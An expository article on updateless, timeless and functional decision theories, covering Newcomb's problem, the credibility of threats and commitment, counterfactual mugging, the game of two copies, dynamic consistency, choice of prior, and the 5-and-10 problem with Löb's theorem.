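# Decision theories that choose policies, and how they respond to threats

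## Choosing an act, choosing a policy, and what makes a threat credible

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm, state or computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. On the usual view, the agent learns what it can about its situation and then takes the act that looks best. Under a smaller family of theories, the agent instead works out the best policy, which is a rule for acting in every situation it might face. It then follows that policy even when another act would now serve it better. The best known of these theories are updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), along with their close relative, timeless decision theory (TDT).

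The difference between choosing an act and choosing a policy matters when an agent faces threats. Once a blackmail letter has arrived, paying may be the recipient's best option. But a blackmailer has less reason to send the letter if they expect the recipient to refuse. An agent who judges each act only when the choice arises can therefore attract threats that an agent who stubbornly refuses to pay would never receive. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether such stubbornness is rational, and about whether it still works when the other side is stubborn too.

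### Expected utility, observations and policies

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome; in the examples below, one dollar counts as one unit. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it this way:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of each, and x is everything the agent has observed. The hooked arrow stands for "if I did a, oⱼ would come about". An agent following any of the theories in this section maximises this sum, but the theories differ in how the arrow is read.

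Updating enters the formula through x. Updating means replacing one's earlier probabilities, the prior, with probabilities given what one has seen. An agent who gives a coin an even chance of heads and then sees it land tails becomes certain of tails, and from then on gives no weight to what would have happened on heads.

A policy is a map from observations to actions, such as taking an umbrella if it rains and leaving it if it does not. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies. Game theorists have long called such a map a strategy. In 1928, John von Neumann argued that any game played out over time reduces to a single stage at which each player picks a plan for all observable contingencies, as Myerson recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009). In most everyday problems, choosing a policy leads to the same acts as choosing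 each act after observing, because the policy that is best by the prior also picks the best act given each observation. The two methods can lead to different acts when somebody reacts to the policy itself or to a forecast of it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a reaction to a forecast is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Should the agent take both boxes, or only box B?

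Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, given what one has observed:

EDT(P, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

P is the agent's probability, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is an expected value. Given that the agent takes only box B, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both boxes, the million is there with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing is worth more, so she takes only box B.

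Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best, given what one has observed:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

G is a graph of what causes what. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act to a and recomputes only what the act causally affects, which does not include the contents of box B. If the agent thinks box B is full with probability p, then one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. She therefore takes both boxes. The predictor has usually predicted this and left box B empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

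Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers end up richer. Their standard reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, which does not make irrationality wise. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, grants that this reply is consistent but argues that it proves little, since any theory's prescriptions are rational by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how the agent reasons, so anybody can collect the million by predictably taking one box. This answers the complaint that the predictor is unfair, but a causal decision theorist can still insist that the contents of the box were fixed before the agent chose.

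### Intervening on the decision instead of the act

Yudkowsky and Soares propose FDT to replace both. It rests on what they call subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend subjunctively on that function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe must both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. The connection is logical, so it holds even if the systems don't affect each other and share no history.

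A predictor who models an agent accurately is, in effect, a second calculator running the agent's decision procedure. So where a follower of CDT imagines changing her physical act, a follower of FDT imagines changing the output of the procedure, and with it everything that depends on that output:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The graph G now has to show logical dependence as well as causal dependence. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" makes box B full with probability 0.99, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it full with probability 0.01. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so the agent takes one box.

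FDT stops agreeing with EDT when a correlation involves no prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be bad news about her health. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke, since a lesion does not model anyone's decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused because it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires, and they rely more on an example about a blackmail letter to argue against EDT.

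No one has explained how to find the logical structure that FDT relies on, as Pearl did for causal structure using observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The agent must also reason about an impossible case, in which a fixed function returns something other than its actual output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which brought the theory into a leading philosophy journal, relies on the same notion of dependence.

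A variant with two transparent boxes matters more for threats, because the agent sees what the predictor has done before choosing. The predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing box B full. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees a full box updates on that fact, compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for box B alone, and takes both. The predictor expects this, so such agents seldom see a full box. The four possible policies have the following expected payoffs, calculated from the prior with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

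| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even though they can see the million. Many people find this absurd, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where people tend to have the opposite intuition. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take a dying traveller out of the desert only in return for $1,000, to be paid on reaching the city. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who would refuse to pay for that reason will almost certainly be left in the desert.

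*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two features of FDT that could explain its answer here. It describes FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, without conditioning on what she has observed, and counts logical effects among the effects of her choice. With transparent boxes, only the refusal to condition matters, since a follower of CDT who chose her rule using the prior would also take one box. Logical effects matter when an agent plays against an exact copy of herself, whose choice her own does not physically affect. A good part of the argument over threats concerns updating alone, so someone could accept that part while rejecting logical effects.

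### The parts of a threat

The target of a threat is in much the same position as the agent before two transparent boxes: the other party has moved, and she can see how. In the simplest case a threatener demands something that costs the target d and announces that he will otherwise do damage D. Carrying out the threat would cost him c. (Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what would have happened without it, a matter for later.)

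Credibility is a matter of the target's probabilities. Let p be her probability that the damage follows if she refuses, and q her probability that it follows even if she pays. Payment buys her a reduction of p − q in the risk, so a target who takes the threat as given does better by paying when

d < (p − q) · D

When a threatener demands $1,000 and threatens $10,000 in damage, she pays if paying lowers the risk of damage by more than ten percentage points. She has little reason to pay even a frightening threatener if he might do the damage anyway.

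The kind of threat depends on the cost c. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. When a firm warns that it will cut its price if a competitor does, Schelling (1980) observes, it merely communicates incentives that it already has. But someone who threatens a costly strike over a few cents of wages, or threatens to ram a car that will not give way, has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it.

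Suppose that c is $2,000 in the example above. If the target pays, the threatener gains $1,000 and she loses $1,000. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he loses $2,000 and she loses $10,000. If she refuses and he lets the matter drop, neither gains or loses anything. The pair of strategies in which he would punish refusal and she pays is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing strategy alone. She would lose $9,000 more by refusing, and his plan to punish refusal costs him nothing because she never refuses.

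Game theorists would say this equilibrium is flawed because it is not subgame perfect. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is an equilibrium in the whole game and in every part of the game that begins at a later point, including parts the players never reach. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea, and Myerson reports that Schelling's treatment of commitment had a decisive influence on Selten. After a refusal, the threatener would lose $2,000 by carrying out the threat and nothing by letting the matter drop, so he lets it drop. The target can work out that the threat is empty, so she refuses.

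Schelling's remedy is commitment. The threatener has no reason to carry out the threat, but he does have a reason to bind himself to it, because if the threat works, he gets what he wants without having to carry it out. He can stake his reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the business to an agent who earns a fee for carrying out the threat and bears none of the cost. Once he is bound, he has no choice left to make, and the target must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000. Schelling says this leaves her the "last clear chance" to avoid the harm. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups these commitments by whether they reduce one's freedom of action, alter one's future payoffs or manipulate risk. He also rejects the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling had made the same point with the example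 of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one.

The target can also protect herself by committing to refuse, sharing the risk with an insurer, or making herself unreachable by messages. Schelling thinks genuine obstinacy may serve her best because it is more convincing than pretense. But the threatener has to see it before he commits himself. If he has already committed, her obstinacy only ensures that the damage happens, and if both commit at the same time, both lose.

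### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Commitment devices have drawbacks and are often unavailable. Some defenders of standard decision theory reply that this is the agent's bad luck and not the theory's fault. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this in 2004 about cases in which agents who cannot bind themselves knowingly make choices that lead to disaster. Meacham objects that an agent with a binding device faces a different problem from an agent without one, so saying that she would have been all right with the device only means that she would have been all right in a different situation.

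Meacham offers a rule under which the agent does, in effect, what she would have bound herself to do, without needing a binding device. She scores each complete strategy by her initial probabilities and utilities, then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation. One objection is that she should act on what she believes now. Meacham replies that the strategy already takes account of what she has learned, since it assigns different acts to different states of belief, and that demanding more presupposes the standard theory. He admits that the rule gives awkward results in other cases. Under the rule, an alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once there. The same problem arises for a target who plans to refuse every threat but might lose her nerve.

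Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if it is rational to commit oneself in advance, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. This reasoning applies to threateners as well as targets. A threatener who would have bound himself to carry out a threat that would also harm him has the same reason to carry it out even if he is not bound. Others can see a signed contract but not a policy that exists only in an agent's mind, so such a policy can deter only someone able to work out what it is. This is why so many of the cases in this literature include a predictor.

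The idea of choosing policies is older than its current names. Edward McClennen in 1990 and David Gauthier in 1994 both defended holding to a plan that was worth adopting, though unlike Meacham they required the agent to have actually committed herself beforehand. Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* is the source of the transparent-box problem as Yudkowsky and Soares tell it. According to the *Timeline of decision theory* that Issa Rice began, Wei Dai described what became UDT in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that February. Dai revised it in February 2010 so that the agent chooses whole policies, and Yudkowsky set out TDT in a paper the same year. Meacham had reached his similar rule by May 2009. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should themselves take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares list all of these authors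 except McClennen as forerunners of FDT, which they published in 2017.

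## Counterfactual mugging and the game of two copies: how timeless and updateless decision theory work

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) both treat a decision as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place, such as the agent's head and a predictor's model of her. Under TDT, the agent updates her probabilities on what she has seen before choosing an output, while under UDT she chooses using her original probabilities, even when her observations have ruled out some of the outcomes she is weighing. This difference doesn't affect her choice in Newcomb's problem, because she sees nothing relevant before she chooses, but in counterfactual mugging it determines whether she hands over $100.

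### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's short summary of August 2009, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, tells the agent to choose as though she controlled the logical output of an abstract computation, the one she is carrying out. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure in words. For each output the computation might return, the agent works out the expected utility of the world given that output, and then she returns the best one. He puts off a formal statement. In the notation used above for FDT, with the updating made explicit, the rule comes to:

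TDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(TDT(P, G, x) = a), Obs = x)

FDT has the same form without the last term.

Yudkowsky adds a new kind of node to Pearl's causal diagrams to work out what follows from an output. Ordinary nodes stand for physical events, while the new node stands for the result of a fixed computation, which the agent can be uncertain about in the same way as a sum she has not finished. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's simulation of her both depend on one such node, so a follower of TDT takes one box for the same reason as a follower of FDT. If the predictor only approximates the agent, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the forecast and attaches a probability to it. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, since such networks are not obviously suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

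The diagrams also show why a follower of TDT ignores some correlations. Yudkowsky replaces the smoking lesion with a gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while gum itself gives a little protection. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't; among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. A follower of EDT who doesn't know whether she has the gene abstains from gum, as she did from smoking. A follower of TDT reasons that if the computation she shares with people like her returned "avoid gum", all of them would avoid it. Avoiding gum would then not be evidence about anyone's genes, and more of them would die, so she chews it.

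Yudkowsky also argues that a follower of TDT can test her predictions by trying the other option. Suppose the predictor has filled box B for 63 of the last 100 players. A follower of CDT who has not foreseen her own choice gives the box a 63% chance of being full, so she would accept a $100 side bet that pays five to one if it is. She then takes both boxes, finds box B empty and loses the bet. A follower of TDT can take one box, or two out of curiosity, and get what she expected either way. Yudkowsky also gives the causal decision theorists' reply, which is that the proper test is for some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to make the agent's choice. In that test, taking two boxes beats taking one. An experiment can't settle the dispute because the two camps disagree about which experiment counts.

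### Dai's algorithm

Wei Dai proposed a different theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), before Yudkowsky's paper appeared. The theory combined ideas from the LessWrong discussions with some of his own. Dai's agent is a program with access to its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits holding all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y, which it chooses as follows.

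1. It starts from a list of programs P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which might be the universe. Some of them call S as a subroutine, or call something logically tied to S, such as a predictor's model that always gives the same answer.
2. For each possible Y, it supposes that S returns Y on input X and estimates how every program on the list would then run. Dai assigns this job to a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that gives a probability to each combination of execution histories.
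3. It multiplies each probability by the utility of those histories and adds up the results.
4. It returns the Y with the highest total.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, condenses steps two and three into a formula:

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E is a combination of histories (one for each program), U is its utility, and M is the mathematical intuition. The agent never deletes the worlds that X has ruled out. It may skip a program that never calls S with input X and does not depend on S's output on X in any other way, because the choice makes no difference there. This saves effort but does not change the probabilities of the other programs.

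An agent that doesn't update can still learn, as Dai shows with an example. An urn holds five red and five white balls. A program draws them one by one and scores the agent's predictions, giving more points the higher the probability assigned to the colour drawn. The best probability to assign to red is always the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. Ordinary updating gives the same figures. Dai's agent finds them without updating because its output after "red" affects only the runs in which a red ball came first. The two methods differ only when the output for one input matters in a world where the agent receives a different input, or none.

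Dai doesn't specify how the mathematical intuition works or how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. Later attempts to replace the intuition with a search for proofs led to the 5-and-10 problem. Dai also treats consequences differently from Yudkowsky. According to LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, TDT took its approach from CDT, whereas Dai leaned towards EDT. The entry quotes Nate Soares, the co-author of FDT, as recalling that Dai does not endorse FDT's causal diagrams and hopes instead for a method of conditioning on uncertain logical facts.

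### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

| Output on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average by the prior |
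|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A follower of UDT pays. The table assumes that Omega never errs, but paying can be worthwhile even if he is much less accurate. Paying costs $100 in half the cases and can bring in $10,000 in the other half, so it is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point.

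An agent who updates on seeing heads gives the tails column no weight. She compares only paying $0 with paying $100, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse. A follower of TDT also refuses, even though she accepts that Omega's forecast depends on her output, since Omega's model of her would return "pay" if her computation did. But the forecast affects her money only if the coin lands tails, and she knows it landed heads. TDT is therefore not fully a theory of choosing policies, because its followers choose one output for every place where their computation runs but judge it only by the worlds consistent with their evidence.

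Parfit's hitchhiker looks like the same problem, since the traveller also has to pay after seeing how things turned out. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time. A policy of paying is then worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so a follower of UDT pays.

A follower of TDT may pay or refuse, depending on the order in which she updates and imagines her options. If she first takes it as settled that she is in the city and then compares outputs, paying is only a loss of $1,000, so she refuses. This is the natural reading of the formula above. But she is in the city because of the driver's forecast, which depends on her output. She could instead use her evidence only to learn about things that her output does not influence, such as the driver's skill, and then work out everything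 else separately for each output. Refusing would then mean being left in the desert, so she would pay. Pearl's standard recipe for counterfactuals uses this second order, and Yudkowsky's one-sentence version of TDT is compatible with either.

Changing the order does not help in counterfactual mugging, because the agent's output does not influence the coin. The same distinction applies to threats. If a blackmailer writes only to people likely to pay, the target is in the hitchhiker's position, because whether she receives a letter depends partly on her own policy.

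### The game of two copies

In February 2010, Dai found a fault in his own rule. Suppose Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 considers returning A and asks what this implies about copy 2's output. If it implies that copy 2 also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that copy 2 returns B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 returns B, then by symmetry returning B implies that copy 2 returns A. Both options then look equally good, so copy 1 may as well return A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so both get nothing.

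Dai's correction, UDT1.1, has the agent set her number aside at first and choose the whole map from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's statement, the value of a map f is:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

M(f, E) is now the probability of the histories E given that the agent implements f. The agent finds the best map, f*, and only then looks up her own input X and returns f*(X). The game of two copies has four maps. Two give both numbers the same letter and earn nothing, while the other two give the numbers different letters and earn $10 for each copy. These last two are tied, but both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way. If they use alphabetical order, for example, number 1 returns A and number 2 returns B.

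In a second example from LessWrong's entry, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. She gets the money only if a simulation of her that saw the coin land the other way makes the same choice. Under the 2009 rule, an agent who expects her other self to choose $10 has reason to choose $10 too, but an agent who optimises the whole map always chooses $20.

Some readers of Dai's proposal doubted that the 2009 rule needed correcting. The rule does not specify the mathematical intuition, and with some intuitions the agent wins the game of two copies. For example, copy 1 returns A if she is certain that copy 2 will return B whatever she does, and copy 2 returns B if she is equally certain that copy 1 will return A. One defence of the old rule set three conditions for an acceptable intuition. It must assign certainty to what follows from each output, be correct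 about the output the agent actually returns, and be correct about what would happen if someone intervened to change that output. An agent with any intuition that meets these conditions wins the game.

Critics called this cheating. They argued that the intuition should be a general method for reasoning about programs, and that a general method would have no grounds for being certain that copy 2 returns B rather than A. The critics seem to have the better case, because two intuitions meet the conditions, one for each winning map, and whoever builds the agent must choose between them by some arbitrary rule. UDT1.1 also needs an arbitrary rule, but puts it in the agent's own code, where both copies can use it.

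Even though the copies share their code and preferences, they fail to coordinate when each considers only how her output correlates with the other's. Agents with different preferences can hardly expect to reach a fair outcome by that reasoning alone. UDT1.1 lets the copies coordinate by giving them a single plan, but this doesn't help a threatener and a target who each have their own. Choosing a whole map also leaves open how to work out what would follow from a map the agent does not implement. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) accordingly treats policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate insights.

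### The argument from dynamic consistency

The main argument for paying Omega is that an agent should not want to bind herself now to a choice she would reject later. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the principle of dynamic consistency, which is that it is rational to choose a plan if and only if it is rational to carry it out at each step.

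According to LessWrong's entry, followers of CDT and EDT violate this principle in counterfactual mugging. Until she sees the coin, a follower of EDT will promise to pay. A follower of CDT will promise only before Omega scans her to make his prediction, because a later promise can't affect what he finds. After the scan, she refuses even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Both refuse to pay after seeing heads.

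Yudkowsky uses the same kind of argument against EDT. In his Newcomb's Soda case, each participant drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One soda gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drank it later receives $1,000,000. The other gives her a desire for vanilla and carries no prize. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Of the earlier participants who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, a follower of EDT picks chocolate, because she expects $900,000 if she chooses it and $101,000 if she chooses vanilla. If she could commit before drinking, she would choose vanilla, because a choice made then is no evidence about the soda, and her expected winnings are $501,000 with vanilla and $500,000 with chocolate.

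Yudkowsky proposes that wanting to commit in advance is a sign of a bad theory when people who make the same choice on the spot do just as well as those who committed to it. Newcomb's Soda meets this condition. So does counterfactual mugging, because Omega pays someone who would simply hand over the money just as much as someone who signed a contract to do so. TDT itself therefore fails Yudkowsky's test, since a follower of TDT would bind herself to pay before the toss, but if she hadn't, she would refuse after seeing heads.

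The test exempts situations in which the other side cannot see a mere intention. Yudkowsky discusses a game of McClennen's in which Row moves first and Column second. If both play safe, each gets 2. If Column could convince Row that she will pass up her best reply, Row would cooperate, getting 4, and Column would get 3. Column would therefore gain by giving up 0.2 to make a visible commitment, which would leave her with 2.8 instead of 2. If she forms the intention without committing visibly, Row may not believe her, and she would then get 1, her worst payoff.

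Consistency also supports carrying out threats. In the example in LessWrong's entry, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Punishing him now would only cost her more. But suppose a theft costs Alice $100 and punishing it costs her another $500, and Bob steals half the time from people who let it go and one time in twenty from people who punish. A policy of letting thefts go costs her $50 on average and a policy of punishing them costs $30, so a follower of UDT punishes. The entry describes giving up subgame perfection as part of the idea of UDT.

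### Paying for a world that is not actual

The obvious objection is that the agent knows that the coin landed heads. No future open to her contains the $10,000. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about FDT and the transparent boxes: the agent can see the million, yet under the theory this counts for nothing. (Whether following a policy at a known loss is irrational comes up again with a case called Bomb.)

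Defenders can answer that, by the same objection, the rescued hitchhiker should keep her money, which strikes most people as wrong. But the cases differ, since the hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, while the agent who pays Omega after heads has gained nothing from being such a person and never will. Someone could consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega, as a follower of TDT does when she updates in the second of the two orders described above.

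LessWrong's entry mentions another defence of paying, which requires no new decision theory. If Omega predicts the agent by simulating her in detail, an agent who sees heads cannot be sure that she is not the simulation. Suppose that she thinks both possibilities equally likely and that, if she is the simulation, she cares about the real agent's money. Paying then has equal chances of gaining $10,000 and losing $100, so even a follower of CDT pays. The defence fails if Omega predicts her choice in a cruder way, for example from her past behaviour.

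The consistency argument gives anyone who expects to meet Omega a good reason to become a person who pays. It is weaker for someone who had never thought about the matter before she saw heads. She can say that she has learned something and changed her mind, as people normally do. A defender of UDT will point out that in ordinary cases she would have approved in advance of acting on what she later learned, but here she would not have. They disagree about whether she is bound at all by her earlier view once she knows more, and comparing payoffs cannot resolve that.

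### Which prior?

If the earlier view does have authority, we still have to specify which earlier view. Paying Omega loses $100 on heads and refusing forgoes $10,000 on tails, so an agent gains on average from being one who pays if her prior gives tails more than about a 1% chance. If her prior already includes the news of heads, she does better to refuse. It is therefore unclear whether a program should pay if someone writes it the day after the toss. A comment under Dai's post suggests that an agent should do whatever its creator would have wanted, on reflection, when writing it. Under that proposal, the program pays if its creator did not yet know how the coin had landed.

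Dai treats the probabilities of the different world programs as part of a description of the agent's preferences. On this reading, the agent pays because she cares about what happens in the tails world, which somewhat weakens the objection that this world is not actual. But this reading also weakens the argument for paying, because an agent need not care about worlds other than her own.

Mathematical facts make the choice of prior even harder. Omega could use the parity of a distant digit of π instead of a coin. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives even and odd a probability of one half each. UDT1.1 has her choose a map before she looks at her input, but it does not stop her from doing arithmetic first. If she has the computing power, she will know the digit by the time she compares maps, and she will refuse to pay if it goes against her. To pay, she needs a prior that leaves out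 the results of some calculations she can do, and it is hard to say how much it should leave out.

An agent who never revises her prior may also be stuck with any mistakes in it. If the prior gives some weight to a world that rewards one policy and severely punishes any departure from it, a follower of UDT1.1 may obey that policy forever, since no observation reduces that weight. Searching through all the maps is also infeasible. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³ of them.

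UDT1.01, a revision published on LessWrong in 2024, addresses both difficulties. It compares the probability of the agent's present situation with the influence of her act there on what happens elsewhere, especially at the beginning. She mostly does what is best in her present situation when the probability is much larger, and mostly keeps to the plan she would have made at the start when the influence is larger. In one class of environments, where the chance of each next observation varies linearly with the probabilities of the agent's acts, her total influence on any one point is limited. She therefore defers to her early self about once or less in expectation, although she may keep deferring in histories she thought very improbable.

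A small game shows how she chooses. She can take a safe reward of 0.5, or fight a monster for a reward of 1 if it is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The chance that the monster is prepared equals p, the probability that she fights. Her expected utility is:

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. A follower of UDT1.01 estimates how likely she is to fight and works out whether fighting slightly more often would help, rather than searching for the best policy directly. She fights if her estimate is below 1/4 and takes the safe reward if it is above. As her estimates come to match her behaviour, she ends up fighting about a quarter of the time. In larger problems, this method can settle on a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would do better. UDT1.1 would find the better policy if it could finish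 its search.

New proposals were still appearing in 2025. LessWrong's entry lists Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (March) and Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November).

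## The 5-and-10 problem: how a program can prove that five dollars beats ten

Dai's updateless agent has to work out what would follow from each output it might return, and Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". Proving theorems about the theory required something more definite. Formal proof was a natural candidate because the agent knows its own source code and the code of the world, so it could prove what each output leads to and return the output with the best result. Vladimir Slepnev wrote down agents of this kind, and Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that they can go wrong even in a very simple decision.

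An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. LessWrong's *5-and-10* entry describes the faulty reasoning. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it concludes that $5 would then be the larger sum, and it takes the $5. A person spots the error at once, because the agent takes the larger sum only if it compares the sums correctly, so it can't use that fact about itself as a premise when comparing them.

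Nobody predicts the agent's choice here and it has nothing to observe, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. CDT, EDT and UDT are all supposed to recommend the ten, so the problem gives no reason to prefer theories that choose policies. It arises when someone tries to write one of these theories as a program that knows its own code, because the program must work out what would happen if it returned an output other than the one it actually returns.

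### An agent that searches for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a version short enough to check by hand. The world is a program, U, that returns 5 if the agent A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. The agent has the code of both programs. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

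If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five. This is surprising because U's code shows that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 10, so one would expect the agent to find no proof that the five is better and to fall back on the ten.

The first is the meaning of the arrow. In formal logic, "P → Q" is a material implication, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. It doesn't mean that P would bring Q about. If P is false, the implication is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuously true. "If Paris is in Japan, then 2 + 2 = 5" is vacuously true. So if the agent takes the five, "A = 10 → U = 0" and "A = 10 → U = 10" are both true. They don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that A is not 10.

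The second is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which are rich enough to express facts about programs and about proofs. Write □P for "P has a proof in the system". Löb's theorem is then:

If the system proves □P → P, it proves P.

The theorem implies that the system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves. This makes the condition harder to meet than it looks, since whatever has a proof is surely true, and one might therefore expect the system to prove □P → P for every sentence.

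Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P", and suppose that the system proves □P → P.

1. Suppose that L has a proof. The system can check this proof, so it also proves that L is provable.
2. From L and the fact that L is provable, the system derives P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P.
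4. The last sentence of step 3 is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
5. The system can check this proof too, so it proves that L is provable, and from that and L it derives P.

The argument needs self-referring sentences and a few basic assumptions about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief make the same assumptions about what an agent knows or believes. The logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic allows self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence, true or false, so the logic is inconsistent. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and it offers two weaker logics.

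### The failure, line by line

Let S be the sentence "taking the five yields 5, and taking the ten yields 0". In symbols, this is (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof that puts the five ahead, so it returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. The agent has not returned 10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
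5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the code of A and U, so the system can go through them itself. It therefore proves □S → S.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
8. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

The proof contains no mistake, and S is true, but only because the agent takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" more broadly for a misleading claim of the form "if I did this, that would follow", including claims an agent reaches without formal proofs.

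The agent can also prove the sentence with x = 5 and y = 10, which is the one a person would read off U's code. Of the nine sentences given by the possible values of x and y, the three with x = 5 are true if the agent takes the five, and the three with y = 10 are true if it takes the ten. Only the sentence with x = 5 and y = 10 is true in both cases. The agent does not act on it, because it is programmed to respond only to proofs that favour the five.

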